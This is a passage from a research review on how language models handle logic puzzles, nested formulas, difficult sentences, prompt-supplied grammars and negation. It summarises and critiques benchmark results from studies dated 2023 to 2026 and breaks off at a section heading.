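*Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on fewer than 5,000 puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. For example, if Ann says "Ben and I are both knaves", she cannot be a knight, so her statement is false and Ben must be a knight. Each training puzzle had three to seven people. The model's accuracy on seven-person puzzles rose from 2% to 80%. On eight-person puzzles it rose from 1% to 67%, so the model generalised to larger puzzles than it was trained on, though only by one person.

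The researchers also reordered the statements in training puzzles or changed one statement. These changes caused fewer new errors after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions. The researchers did not test paraphrases or compare random seeds.

The model also improved on two American mathematics competitions, with scores rising relative to the starting model's by 125% on AIME and 38% on AMC. No control model received the same amount of reinforcement learning on other tasks. The model's answers had grown from about 500 tokens to 2,000, so it may have improved partly by learning to write longer solutions.

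Liu, Fan and colleagues (2025) ran a better-controlled comparison in *SynLogic*. They created 35 kinds of puzzle, including sudoku and code-breaking, and trained two copies of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for the same number of steps. They trained one copy on mathematics and programming, and the other on mathematics, programming and the puzzles. Scores are in percent.

| Benchmark | Without puzzles | With puzzles |
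|---|---|---|
| BBEH (difficult reasoning) | 18.5 | 28.6 |
| KOR-Bench (unfamiliar rules) | 58.6 | 65.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 55.2 | 57.5 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 34.5 | 35.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 39.5 | 40.7 |

The largest gains were on BBEH and KOR-Bench, but some of the training puzzle types came from these benchmarks, so the model had practised similar tasks. The gain on AIME was less than half a problem in a set of 30. Still, mathematics performance did not fall even though puzzles took up part of the training. Liu and colleagues did not test puzzles larger than those in training or report how much results varied between seeds.

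The choice of training puzzles also matters. *Scaling the Scaling Logic* (2026) compares an existing puzzle collection with new puzzles that an automated system developed from it. With almost the same number of puzzles and 240 training steps for each set, training on the new puzzles led to scores 4.9 points higher on AIME 2025 and 0.9 points higher on BBEH. But adding ARC-AGI, a set of visual pattern puzzles, to a mixture of mathematics and logic lowered AIME scores by 3.9 to 5.0 points. This comparison measures transfer to other benchmarks and does not isolate the effects of depth or wording.

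The largest reported transfer to mathematics comes from *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026). A 7-billion-parameter model was trained on example solutions to puzzles and then with reinforcement learning. It improved on puzzles with larger grids than those in training. The share of olympiad problems in OlymMATH-Hard that it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 16% to 36%, although neither phase included mathematics. As with the cellular automata, a higher score over many attempts may only mean that the answers became more varied. The baseline is again the model before training.

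### Logic before language

A transformer can also train on logic problems before any ordinary text, as it does on brackets in pre-pretraining. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) collected 247 rules of inference and generated proofs from them. They trained a transformer with 254 million parameters to write the next step of a proof, given the premises, the goal and the steps so far. After 2.5 billion tokens of this, the model trained on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text.

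| First phase | Perplexity on text | Average on 17 simple tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.18 | 77.3 |
| Sorting and similar procedures | 11.09 | 76.8 |
| Brackets | 11.07 | 80.3 |
| Logical proofs | 11.07 | 87.4 |

Training first on proofs was no better than training first on brackets for predicting text, and all four models scored around 80% on BLiMP. The advantage of proofs appeared on the simple tasks, which include changing word forms, answering questions about a passage and combining operations. However, Cheng and colleagues kept only tasks on which at least one model with an artificial first phase had reached 80%, which favours those models over the one without that phase.

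Cheng and colleagues also trained only one model per condition on the full amount of text, and scores seem to have fluctuated. Their main claim is that the logic model reached an average of 80% with 36 billion fewer tokens of text than the model without a first phase needed. Yet the model without a first phase finished at 77.3%, so its score must have fallen after reaching 80%. The logic model's seven-point lead over the model trained first on brackets is large enough to make the experiment worth repeating with more seeds. They did not test logical reasoning in ordinary language or proofs deeper than those in training, so the experiment does not show whether early practice with proofs improves logical reasoning later.

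### Solving nested formulas one level at a time

The clearest tests of depth use formulas instead of sentences. *Exploring Depth Generalization in Large Language Models for Solving Recursive Logic Tasks* (Zhiyuan He, 2026) trained small GPT-2 models to evaluate expressions made of 0, 1, "and", "or" and "not", with at most five operators. The study then varied the number of operators and the depth of nesting separately. The table shows accuracy in percent, where guessing gives about 50.

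| Depth of nesting | 5 operators | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 86 | 70 | 66 | 80 | 74 |
| 5 | 98 | 82 | 57 | 56 | 62 | 66 |
| 6 | – | 64 | 54 | 53 | 54 | 53 |
| 7 | – | – | 48 | 53 | 51 | 53 |

The paper concludes that depth is a much greater obstacle than length, because accuracy had an average correlation of −0.92 with depth and −0.21 with length. But a correlation measures a steady trend, so it misses the sharp drop in accuracy just beyond the training length. At depth 4, which appeared in training, three extra operators cut accuracy from 100% to 66%. Unfamiliar lengths and unfamiliar depths both reduced accuracy, and greater depth made the loss worse.

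The models more likely failed because they never learned a procedure that works at every depth than because they had a fixed number of layers, which is the paper's explanation. The paper assumes that each layer can resolve one level of nesting. If the number of layers were the main problem, eight-layer models should have handled depths that four-layer models could not, but their accuracy differed by no more than one point at any depth up to ten.

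The proposed remedy, called looped locate-and-replace, divides the work between two transformers. In the notation of these experiments, operators follow their inputs, so "10+" means "1 or 0" and "0-" means "not 0". To evaluate "10+0-*", where "*" means "and", the system works as follows:

1. The locator marks the end of every part that is ready to evaluate, here "10+" and "0-".
2. A program cuts the expression at these marks.
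3. The replacer evaluates each part and copies everything else, which gives "11*".
4. The system repeats the process on the shorter expression and gets "1".

This system writes out a simpler expression each round, whereas a looped transformer passes vectors from one round to the next. After training on depths up to five, it scored 66.7% at depth 12, compared with 51.8% for a transformer that answered directly. These are yes-or-no problems, so a system that solved a third of them and guessed the rest would also score 66.7%. The system's accuracy also fell more slowly on truth tables and on arithmetic, where the direct transformer was close to zero by depth 8.

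When an ablation kept the loop but removed the division into locating and replacing, accuracy fell to zero by depth 8, so repetition alone was not enough. The ablation removed both parts together, so it cannot show which mattered more. The designer also supplied much of the solution, including the order of evaluation and the program that cuts the expression. The experiments used fixed seeds and did not compare results across several. The expressions contain no natural language, so the system never had to work out the structure of a sentence before applying the rules.

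## Large language models on difficult sentences

Commercial language models learn grammar mostly from huge amounts of ordinary text, without parse trees or built-in rules. In 2023 they seemed unable to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Much of that failure came from how researchers asked, and newer models soon did better. On deeply nested or misleading sentences, the strongest models do far better when they reason before answering. Reasoning has helped less with language-specific rules outside English and with large unfamiliar grammars.

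### Asking for a judgement

In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked two versions of GPT-3 and an early ChatGPT whether 80 sentences, half of them ungrammatical, were grammatically correct. They asked each model about each sentence ten times. The sentences covered eight phenomena, including agreement, adjective order, words like "ever" and centre embedding.

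The models got 57% right, where guessing would give 50%. They answered yes three-quarters of the time, and none of them beat chance on the ungrammatical sentences. When a sentence was repeated ten times, an average of 1.8 answers differed from the model's usual answer, where the maximum would be five. This instability did not cause the low accuracy. When the researchers counted only each model's usual answer, the share of yes answers rose to 85%.

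Eighty native speakers judged the same sentences and rejected far more of the ungrammatical ones than the models did. The speakers also became more accurate when the sentences were repeated, but the models did not. Dentella and colleagues concluded that nobody should yet treat language models as theories of human language.

### What probabilities can show

In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) replied by turning the 80 sentences into minimal pairs and comparing the probabilities that models gave to the two versions. The GPT-3 models scored at or near 100% on everything except centre embedding, where people had scored only 47.1%. The probabilities also predicted which individual sentences people would accept, with correlations of about 0.7 in absolute value.

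Some of the human "errors" were probably real differences between speakers. For example, 43% of participants accepted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which Dentella and colleagues had labelled ungrammatical.

In their reply, Hu and colleagues also found that people had to press one of two keys, while the models could answer freely. When Hu's team gave the models the instructions that people had seen, the bias towards yes disappeared in all but the older GPT-3. Both GPT-3 models still scored near chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than people, even by the original answer key.

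A minimal pair shows whether a model prefers the grammatical version of two otherwise matched sentences. It can't reveal a bias towards yes, because the model never has to accept or reject a single sentence. A prompted judgement can reveal that bias, but it also requires the model to understand what "grammatically correct" means and turn its preference into an answer. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns that these extra demands make errors hard to interpret and may lead researchers to underestimate a model's knowledge of syntax.

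The 2023 result therefore does little to show that the models had not learned the rules. But it is good evidence that they were useless as grammar checkers, which matters more to anyone who wants to ask a model whether a sentence is correct.

### Who deceived whom?

One way to avoid the dispute is to ask about a sentence's meaning. In *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2024) wrote 40 short questions with common verbs and no negation. For example, if "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary", did Mary deceive Lucy? They asked seven models each question three times with no limit on the answer's length and three times with an instruction to answer in one word. They also tested 400 people.

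GPT-4 was the most accurate model, at 83%. Falcon and Llama 2 scored 66%, and the other four scored at or below chance. Even Falcon, the most stable model, gave the same answer three times in only 83% of cases. People were mostly right and rarely changed their answers, and 51 of them made no mistakes.

The models did better when they had to answer in one word, so writing an explanation did not help them. The scoring exaggerates the advantage of one-word answers, because the researchers counted only the first relevant part of a reply in that condition and ignored any later contradictions.

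Half of the questions also have a debatable answer. After "Steve hugged Molly and Donna was kissed by Molly", the expected answer to "Was Molly kissed?" is no, but strictly speaking the text leaves this open. When reply length was unlimited, the researchers accepted evasive replies that contained no clear error, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

In *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages*, Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in 12 languages with three models from 2024 and early 2025. The table shows estimated accuracy in percent for four of the languages.

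| Language | People | GPT-4o | Grok-3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 94 | 82 | 91 | 75 |
| Spanish | 95 | 94 | 92 | 91 |
| Italian | 94 | 89 | 91 | 93 |
| Japanese | 98 | 59 | 59 | 51 |

In English, GPT-4o did no better than GPT-4, though Grok-3 came close to human performance. GPT-4o's scores in Spanish and DeepSeek-V3's in Italian were not significantly different from people's. A model that matches people in Spanish probably has some way of working out who did what to whom. The Japanese scores show that this ability does not always carry over to another language, even one with a great deal of text online.

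### Nested clauses with odd meanings

A model can often guess who did what from general knowledge. In "The cat that the dog chased meowed", it helps to know that cats meow and dogs chase them. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) introduces CenterBench, a test with 9,720 questions about 360 centre-embedded sentences, each with one to six nested clauses. Half of the sentences are implausible, such as "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail", so that general knowledge doesn't help.

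They tested DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, along with a reasoning version or mode of each. Without reasoning, accuracy fell from about 80% with one nested clause to between 24% and 52% with six. Plausible and implausible sentences were about equally hard with one or two nested clauses. From three clauses on, the models did better on plausible sentences, and with six the average difference was more than nine points.

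That average doesn't show where accuracy is low. The table gives Claude's accuracy in percent. Easy questions ask what someone did or who did something to them, and hard questions ask what led to an action or followed from it.

| Questions | Depth | Plausible, no reasoning | Implausible, no reasoning | Plausible, reasoning | Implausible, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 99.2 | 95.4 | 100.0 | 99.2 |
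| Easy | 3 | 84.1 | 66.9 | 97.9 | 93.4 |
| Easy | 6 | 80.9 | 43.0 | 94.6 | 91.9 |
| Hard | 1 | 44.5 | 51.2 | 73.3 | 58.3 |
| Hard | 3 | 38.3 | 29.4 | 74.6 | 79.2 |
| Hard | 6 | 18.0 | 15.6 | 58.8 | 60.8 |

On easy questions at depth six, Claude lost 38 points without reasoning when the meaning became implausible, but fewer than three with reasoning. Claude could therefore work out the structure of these sentences, but did not do so reliably when it had to answer at once. General knowledge had hidden this failure on the plausible sentences. In contrast, reasoning helped DeepSeek and Gemini more on plausible sentences than on implausible ones.

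The hard questions are weaker evidence about grammar. Claude got fewer than half of the plausible ones right at depth one, where the sentences are as simple as "The dog that the mailman startled barked". The problem there must be the questions, which include "What is the consequence of the dog's involvement?" (the expected answer is "none"). Nesting makes the questions harder still, but a score of 60% at depth six does not measure how well Claude parses.

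The two halves also differ in more than meaning. The implausible sentences contain more unusual verbs, such as "echolocated", and more verbs with a preposition, such as "trumpeted at". Putting several of these together at the end of a sentence probably makes it harder to read, whatever it means.

Reasoning occasionally lowered accuracy. On implausible sentences at depth one, it reduced Claude's accuracy on medium questions from 95.0% to 82.5%. These questions include counting the people or animals in a sentence, and some of the written reasoning contains the right count, followed by doubts and a wrong answer.

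Madhusudan and colleagues also ran a pilot with 24 people on sentences at depths one to four. On plausible sentences, the participants scored 83%, 67%, 39% and 72%, respectively. People are unlikely to understand sentences better at depth four than at depth three, and each figure comes from three people reading a single sentence. The pilot is too small to show whether people rely on meaning in the same way as the models.

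### Sentences that mislead people

Centre embedding strains a reader's memory, while garden-path sentences lead the reader to an interpretation that later words rule out. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) tested people and 31 models on four kinds of garden path and three other difficult structures. Reasoning cannot be turned off in OpenAI's reasoning models, so the researchers compared low and high effort. The table shows accuracy in percent. The garden paths are the rows with "hunted", "houses", "saw" and "hired".

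| Sentence | Question | People | GPT-5, low effort | GPT-5, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. | Did the man hunt the deer? | 13.3 | 32 | 87 |
| The complex houses married soldiers. | Are there complex houses? | 18.5 | 45 | 81 |
| No head injury is too trivial to be ignored. | Can you ignore head injuries? | 28.0 | 83 | 82 |
| The policeman saw the lights were off. | Did the policeman see the lights? | 29.7 | 45 | 92 |
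| The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat. | Who did the student like? | 32.3 | 98 | 98 |
| The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain. | Did the barber climb the mountain? | 36.9 | 100 | 99 |
| The chef hired last month worked overtime. | Did the chef hire someone? | 41.7 | 65 | 94 |

People averaged 28.3%, while GPT-5 averaged 65.6% at low effort and 88.9% at high effort. GPT-5 was already almost perfect on sentences with two nested clauses at low effort, and nearly all of the gain at high effort came from garden-path sentences. An older reasoning model, o3, gained only 8.3 points.

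The participants saw one word at a time, for less than half a second each, could not look back, and had five seconds to answer. A model has the whole sentence available throughout, so this result does not mean that GPT-5 understands English better than people do. Amouyal and colleagues suggest that this constant access explains why models do so well on structures that tax memory. Extra memory is little help with garden-path sentences, which require the reader to give up an interpretation.

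The scores here also depend on the answer key. The expected answer to the question about the deer is no, but the man may well have been hunting it. The sentence about the policeman has the same problem. Some of GPT-5's improvement may come from learning to answer only from what a sentence states.

Small models can look better on this test than they are. Because there are only two possible answers, a model that guesses scores about 50%, while one that falls for the garden path scores much less. Without reasoning, the smallest Qwen model (0.6 billion parameters) got 45.0% of the garden paths right, while one with 14 billion got 19.5%, close to the human score of 25.8%. The larger model probably scored lower because it read well enough to be misled. Reasoning lowered the smallest model's score by an average of 25.7 points across all seven structures.

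The order of difficulty across the seven structures was often similar for people and models, with a correlation of 0.93 for o4-mini. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) compares the probabilities that models give to words with the time that people take to read them. In one kind of garden path, GPT-2 makes the words that reveal the mistake about 16 times less probable than in an unambiguous version. People also slow down at these words, but differences in probability do not fully account for the slowdown in any of the models tested. People seem to need extra time to reinterpret the sentence, and next-word probabilities do not capture this.

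### A reasoning model as a linguist

Murphy, Leivada and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*, returned to direct questions about grammar. They gave o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model set to high effort, 26 prompts, three times each. They concluded that the model lacks a basic grasp of sentence structure and that more computing power will not easily fix this.

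Some of their examples are much stronger evidence than others. The model accepted "Fewer athletes have been to Beijing than I have", which makes no sense, and "The doctor the nurse the hospital had hired met John", which is missing a verb. Both are well-known illusions that people often accept too. When the researchers asked about 16 other sentences, the model rejected all 11 ungrammatical ones and three of the five grammatical ones, which is the opposite of the 2023 bias towards yes. But one of those three was "Jimmy expected himself to win Saul", which works only if Saul is a prize, and most readers would probably reject it too.

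Other failures are harder to excuse. When asked for an ungrammatical sentence, which a person could produce by reciting random words, the model wrote a strange but grammatical one. On another attempt it wrote "Who did who see?", which is an ordinary question when someone has misheard two names. It produced ungrammatical sentences after the researchers pointed out its mistakes, so it could break a rule but did not check that it had done so.

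Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is small and that they have no human scores. They also didn't test a version of the model without reasoning, so the study can't show whether reasoning helped. o3-mini was far from the best model available when the paper came out in December 2025, so its results are weak evidence for a claim about the limits of scale.

### Applying a grammar from the prompt

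When a model is tested on English, it is hard to tell whether it is applying a rule or remembering similar sentences. In *RELIC*, Petty, Hu and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by putting a new, randomly generated grammar in the prompt and asking the model whether a string fits it. For example, if the rules are S → A B, B → A A and A → t, the string "t t" does not fit, but "t t t" does, because the first t is an A, the other two form a B, and the A and B form an S.

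The benchmark has 200 grammars with up to 500 rules for combining symbols, and strings of up to 50 symbols. Guessing scores 50%.

| Model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| o3 | 70.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 63.4 |
| o4-mini | 59.2 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 54.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.9 |
| Three small open models | 48 to 49 |

Most of the models did well above chance on small grammars, but all of them fell to about chance on the largest. Accuracy also dropped quickly once strings had more than about 5 to 15 symbols. Training a model to reason did not guarantee a better score, since o4-mini did worse than GPT-4.1-mini. Models with and without this training could write out steps before answering, so these figures don't measure how well they do without those steps.

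Petty and colleagues read the models' reasoning steps where OpenAI had not hidden them. The models often began with the right method, building a parse tree from the rules, but then switched to a shortcut, such as judging whether the string looked plausible. As problems got harder, the length of their reasoning also increased by less than the method requires.

The amount of work involved explains much of why models score low on large grammars. A textbook parsing method tries every rule on every way of splitting every stretch of the string. That takes about 8,000 checks for 50 rules and 10 symbols, and about 10 million for 500 rules and 50 symbols. No model writes out nearly that many steps. A person working by hand would fail too, though a short computer program would finish in seconds. The low scores are therefore weak evidence about whether a model understands the rules. They do show that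 models guess when they stop before finishing, instead of reporting that they have not finished.

*Diagnosing CFG Interpretation in LLMs* (April 2026) reports that models can follow the syntax of a new grammar but produce output with the wrong meaning or effect, and that performance falls as the constraints become more complex. *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (April 2026) also finds that performance falls with complexity, dropping sharply from context-free languages, the type used in RELIC, to context-sensitive ones. Small transformers trained on example strings do not follow this order of difficulty, as the results on k-Shuffle Dyck showed, but learning a rule from examples is a different task from applying a written one.

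### Grammar tests in 2026

Models released in 2026 appear to have no published results on CenterBench, the seven difficult structures or RELIC. The older scores probably understate what current models can do, given how much GPT-5 gained from reasoning in 2025. GPT-5.4 scored above 90% in every category of PoSH-Bench when asked which of two sentences was grammatical.

The clearest remaining weakness is in other languages. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, August 2026) tested how well 53 models judged whether single sentences were correct in 30 languages, from English to Dzongkha. The score is a correlation between a model's answers and the correct ones, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most models scored close to 0, and the best reached 0.36. That would mean about 68% right if half the sentences were correct and the model was as likely to reject a good sentence as to accept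 a bad one. In practice, models mostly erred by accepting bad sentences, as in 2023. Reasoning reliably improved translation, but it helped less with finding errors and made some models worse.

These scores are low partly because professional linguists at RWS, a language-services company, wrote the items around rules that English lacks, then kept the ones that were hardest for leading models. The scores therefore don't estimate how often a model misjudges an ordinary sentence. The answer key also follows each language's official standard, which native speakers sometimes break. Still, Burkert and colleagues give the example of a Finnish suffix with the wrong kind of vowel, a mistake they say a child would notice. People would not share that kind of failure, and reasoning has not yet eliminated it in models.

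Even in English, models do worse on sentences with rare words, but so do people. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) replaces the words in BLiMP's minimal pairs with more or less common ones. It tested three native speakers on eight sets of pairs, chosen because models had declined on them. On these sets, the accuracy of nine models fell by 6.7 points between the most common and the rarest words, and the speakers also did worse on the rare-word versions. On the pairs where at least two of the three speakers agreed with the official answer, the models' accuracy fell by 4.2 points. More than a third of the models' decline therefore came from sentences that people also found doubtful. The rest is a small but real failure of lexical generalisation, since the grammatical rule is the same however rare the words are.

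## Large language models on negation and logical inference

The strongest models of 2026 can apply a stated rule of negation almost without error when they reason before answering, even if researchers reorder the premises. Small models often change their answers when only the wording or order changes, and large models sometimes do too when they must answer immediately. But several of the worst published scores are due partly to ambiguous questions or crude scoring, so they are weaker evidence about logic than they seem.

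### Four readings of "not"

Suppose a manual has two rules: alarm A is on if alarm B is not on, and alarm B is on if alarm A is not on. These rules allow two situations, one with only A on and one with only B on. With three alarms in a circle, each on if the next one is not, the rules allow no situation at all. Whether a reader should conclude that A is on depends on the convention for "not", and logicians use several:

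| Reading | The answer is yes if | Two alarms | Three alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credulous | A is on in at least one allowed situation | Yes | No |
| Sceptical | A is on in every allowed situation | No | Yes, since there are none |
| Well-founded | A is on without relying on a circle of negations | Undefined | Undefined |
| Negation as failure | A search for a proof of A succeeds | The search never ends | The search never ends |

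Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026), in *Not What You Meant*, tested whether models follow the reading the prompt specifies. They generated 120 sets of rules, three-quarters of them with a circle of negations, and used logic solvers to find the correct answers. The table shows accuracy in percent. For the last column, they put the same rules in four orders and counted how often a model's answer changed.

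| Model | Credulous | Sceptical | Well-founded | Negation as failure | Answer changed with order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 100 | 98 | 81 | 100 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 72 | 61 | 74 | 59 | 54 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 72 | 64 | 31 | 43 | 67 |
| Llama 3 8B | 62 | 67 | 36 | 31 | 64 |

The perfect scores come from rule sets of a single size, so they don't show how the two best models would do on larger ones. In the reordering test, Claude Sonnet 5 got about two of 640 prompts wrong. o4-mini's errors followed a clear pattern in which it identified that a circularity left a statement undefined, but then treated the statement as false.

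Some of the low scores still overstate how well the models reasoned. When the rules allowed no situation, Llama 3 8B gave the correct sceptical answer for 25 of 30 rule sets, but the correct credulous answer for only two of the same 30. It never mentioned that no situation was possible, so it had probably reached "yes" by following the rules forward and ignoring the circle. DeepSeek-R1's 31% understates its reasoning, because it usually reached the right conclusion about undefined statements but then often chose the wrong option.

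The three weakest models are also old. The newer open model Gemma 4 31B scored between 78% and 100% on the four readings in a separate set of problems, some of which require searching through many combinations.

Bao and colleagues tried three remedies on smaller sets of problems about the well-founded reading. The first was a neuro-symbolic system in which the model translated the text into formal rules and a solver worked out the answers. This raised Qwen's accuracy from 59% to 95% and Llama's from 49% to 74%. The second was a prompt that told the model to decide whether each statement was true, false or undefined before answering. It raised Qwen's accuracy to 82%, but Llama's did not improve if replies without a clear answer count as wrong. The third was to fine-tune a small Gemma model on solutions that a solver had checked. Its score rose from 18 to 40 out of 44 on problems worded like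 those in training, but this improvement did not carry over to abstract wordings of the same problems, where its score fell from 30 to 28.

### "Incorrect" and "not correct"

If Ben will probably come to the party, he might come. But if Ben will probably come and Eve will probably come, it does not follow that both probably will. If each has an independent 60% chance of coming, the chance that both come is 36%. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, asked 29 models 14,320 yes-or-no questions about inferences like these. They switched off chain of thought wherever they could, so the test mostly measures immediate answers.

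A model that always answers "yes" can get a respectable average on such a test. Hasan and colleagues therefore report a floor,

floor = min(accuracy when "yes" is correct, accuracy when "no" is correct),

which is 0 for a model that always gives the same answer and 50% for one that guesses. Only nine models exceeded 50%, and the best, Gemma 4 31B, reached 67.5%.

The strongest models make many of their errors on negated questions. On questions without negation, Gemma 4 31B accepted 97.7% of the valid inferences and rejected 98.0% of the invalid ones, while Claude Opus 4.7 accepted 89.2% and rejected 87.0%. Most of the other models did poorly even without negation, and only ten of the 29 exceeded a floor of 50%. The smallest Qwen 3 model accepted nearly all the inferences, both valid and invalid.

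To test whether the form of the negation matters, the researchers compared "Is it incorrect that…?" and "Is it invalid to conclude that…?" with versions that use "not correct" and "not valid". Average accuracy was 52.3% with the prefix "in-" and 33.6% with "not". Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 78.5% to 17.5%, and Opus 4.7 from 78.1% to 20.8%.

These drops look worse than they are. In conversation, "Is it not correct that Ben might come?" usually invites agreement, so someone who thinks he might come would say "yes", but the answer key requires "no". Hasan and colleagues acknowledge the ambiguity but count these answers as errors. Under the conversational reading, Sonnet would score 82.5% and Opus 79.2%, about the same as with the prefix. The test cannot distinguish a model that interprets the question as a request for agreement from one that ignores "not", because both would give the same answers.

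Changing the content of an inference can also change whether its conclusion is reasonable, even when the form stays the same. Given that each of two people would probably attend an event, Sonnet correctly refused in 96% of cases to infer that both probably would. When the premises were that one person would probably attend an event and would probably give a presentation there, it refused the corresponding inference in only 56% of cases. This inference has the same invalid form, but people who give a presentation at an event also attend it, so the conclusion is reasonable. General knowledge influenced Sonnet's answers to a question about form, which is a failure of logical generalisation but would do little harm in ordinary use.

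### Syllogisms with real and invented words

Replacing the words with nonsense is a cleaner way to remove general knowledge. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026) wrote 40 syllogisms, short arguments such as "All calculators are machines, all computers are calculators, therefore some machines are not computers". They also made three variants of each: one with nonsense words like "blargs" and "zimons", one with the premises swapped, and one with both changes.

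Fourteen models judged the validity of these arguments with an average accuracy of 81.7%. Six scored above 95% and five below 70%, so few were close to the average. The table gives percentages for five models.

| Model | Accuracy | Valid arguments accepted | Same answer in all four versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6 | 99.1 | 99.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 95.8 | 91.6 | 89.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.8 | 46.7 | 66.2 |
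| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.3 | 50.7 | 51.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.2 | 16.2 | 75.0 |

Gemini's answers hardly depended on the words or the order. Llama 3.2 3B also looks fairly consistent, but only because it rejected nearly everything, so its consistency is not a sign of accuracy.

Poddar and colleagues also report belief bias, a tendency to accept arguments with plausible conclusions and reject those with implausible ones. Twelve of the 14 models did better when validity and plausibility agreed, and the average gap across all 14 was 10.8 points. But the researchers labelled nonsense conclusions "unbelievable", which unbalanced the comparison. Their totals imply that 64 of the 82 arguments where validity and plausibility agreed were invalid, while 58 of the 78 where they conflicted were valid. A model that rejected every argument would therefore score 78% on the first group and 26% on the second,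 an apparent bias of 52 points even though beliefs played no part. This probably explains Llama 3.2 3B's bias of 46.9 points. The gaps of less than two points in the four best models are more informative, because they show that neither beliefs nor a habit of rejecting arguments affected those models much.

The study cannot show whether reasoning helps, because one of its prompts told models to think step by step but also to reply with exactly one word.

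### Changing only the numbers

The "Alice in Wonderland" problem states how many brothers and sisters Alice has and asks how many sisters each brother has. If she has three brothers and two sisters, the answer is three, because Alice is also their sister. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, changed the numbers and asked each model each version at least 30 times. The 2023 GPT-4 was right almost every time with one set of numbers and almost never with another.

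The same models reliably answered how many girls the family had in total, which is the same number, so simple errors in arithmetic or reading do not explain the failure. They apparently failed when they had to work out the family relationships from a brother's point of view.

Reasoning models did better but were still unstable. Nezhurina and colleagues used a version about male and female friends to avoid problems that the models might have seen in training. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 58.8% on it, and its score varied widely with the numbers in the problem, although it scored 97.3% on MATH-500, a set of much harder mathematics problems. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored 94.3% on MATH-500 and 0.3% on the friends problem. Such a low score suggests that the smaller model misread the question the same way nearly every time. OpenAI's o1-preview was much more stable.

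After fine-tuning on examples of the original Alice problem, Llama 3.1 8B went from almost no correct answers to nearly perfect accuracy on most sets of numbers. It also coped when Bob replaced Alice, but it failed on a version that mentioned both, so it had not learned a general solution. Similarly, the networks trained on small grammars did well on new instances of familiar patterns but poorly on closely related patterns.

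The models in these experiments date from 2023 to early 2025, so the results do not show whether the best current models still fluctuate.

### "Should" and "should not"

Two audits have tested negation in moral advice. In one of their dilemmas, a repairman cannot afford an operation for his daughter and could easily rob a store. A model has to agree or disagree with either "He should rob the store" or "He should not rob the store". Agreeing with the first or disagreeing with the second counts as endorsing the robbery, so a consistent model should endorse it equally often with either wording.

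In *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, Elkins and Chun (2026) collected 39,975 decisions from 23 models on 14 such dilemmas, with four wordings of each. The gap between the highest and lowest endorsement rates across wordings averaged 52 percentage points. When the proposal contained "should not", small open models appeared to endorse the prohibited action 80% of the time.

The second audit casts doubt on that measure. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, tested 16 models and had two people read 198 of the responses, including the explanations. Of the 102 responses that the simple measure counted as endorsements, 39 were not endorsements. The measure did worst on the wording "He should not save his daughter if it means he must rob the store", where 26 of 57 apparent endorsements (45.6%) were false. In 17 of those 26, the model opposed the action, and in most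 of the rest it was undecided or refused to judge. That wording also changes more than the negation, since someone can object to the idea that a father should not save his daughter and still not approve of robbery.

The correction removes much of the effect. Averaged over the 16 models, the simple measure rises from about 28% for "should" to 42% for "should not" and 65% for the longer negated wording. Estimates based on the human reading are 34%, 26% and 42% for the same three wordings. These estimates rest on a small sample but suggest that the first audit's 52-point average is much too high.

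The small open models still have a problem. They agreed with "should" proposals 24% of the time and with "should not" proposals 23% of the time, so they disagreed about three-quarters of the time either way. A habit of answering "disagree" explains this better than approval of robbery does. People read some of the responses, and in nearly a third of those from these models, the explanation contradicted the decision, compared with 3% to 5% for commercial models.

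The models had to state their decision before explaining it, so these were immediate answers. With reasoning enabled, Grok 4.1's average swing between wordings fell from 47 points to 20. Neither audit tested whether models obey instructions that contain "not", because all the proposals were about what someone else should do.

### How "not" gets lost inside the network

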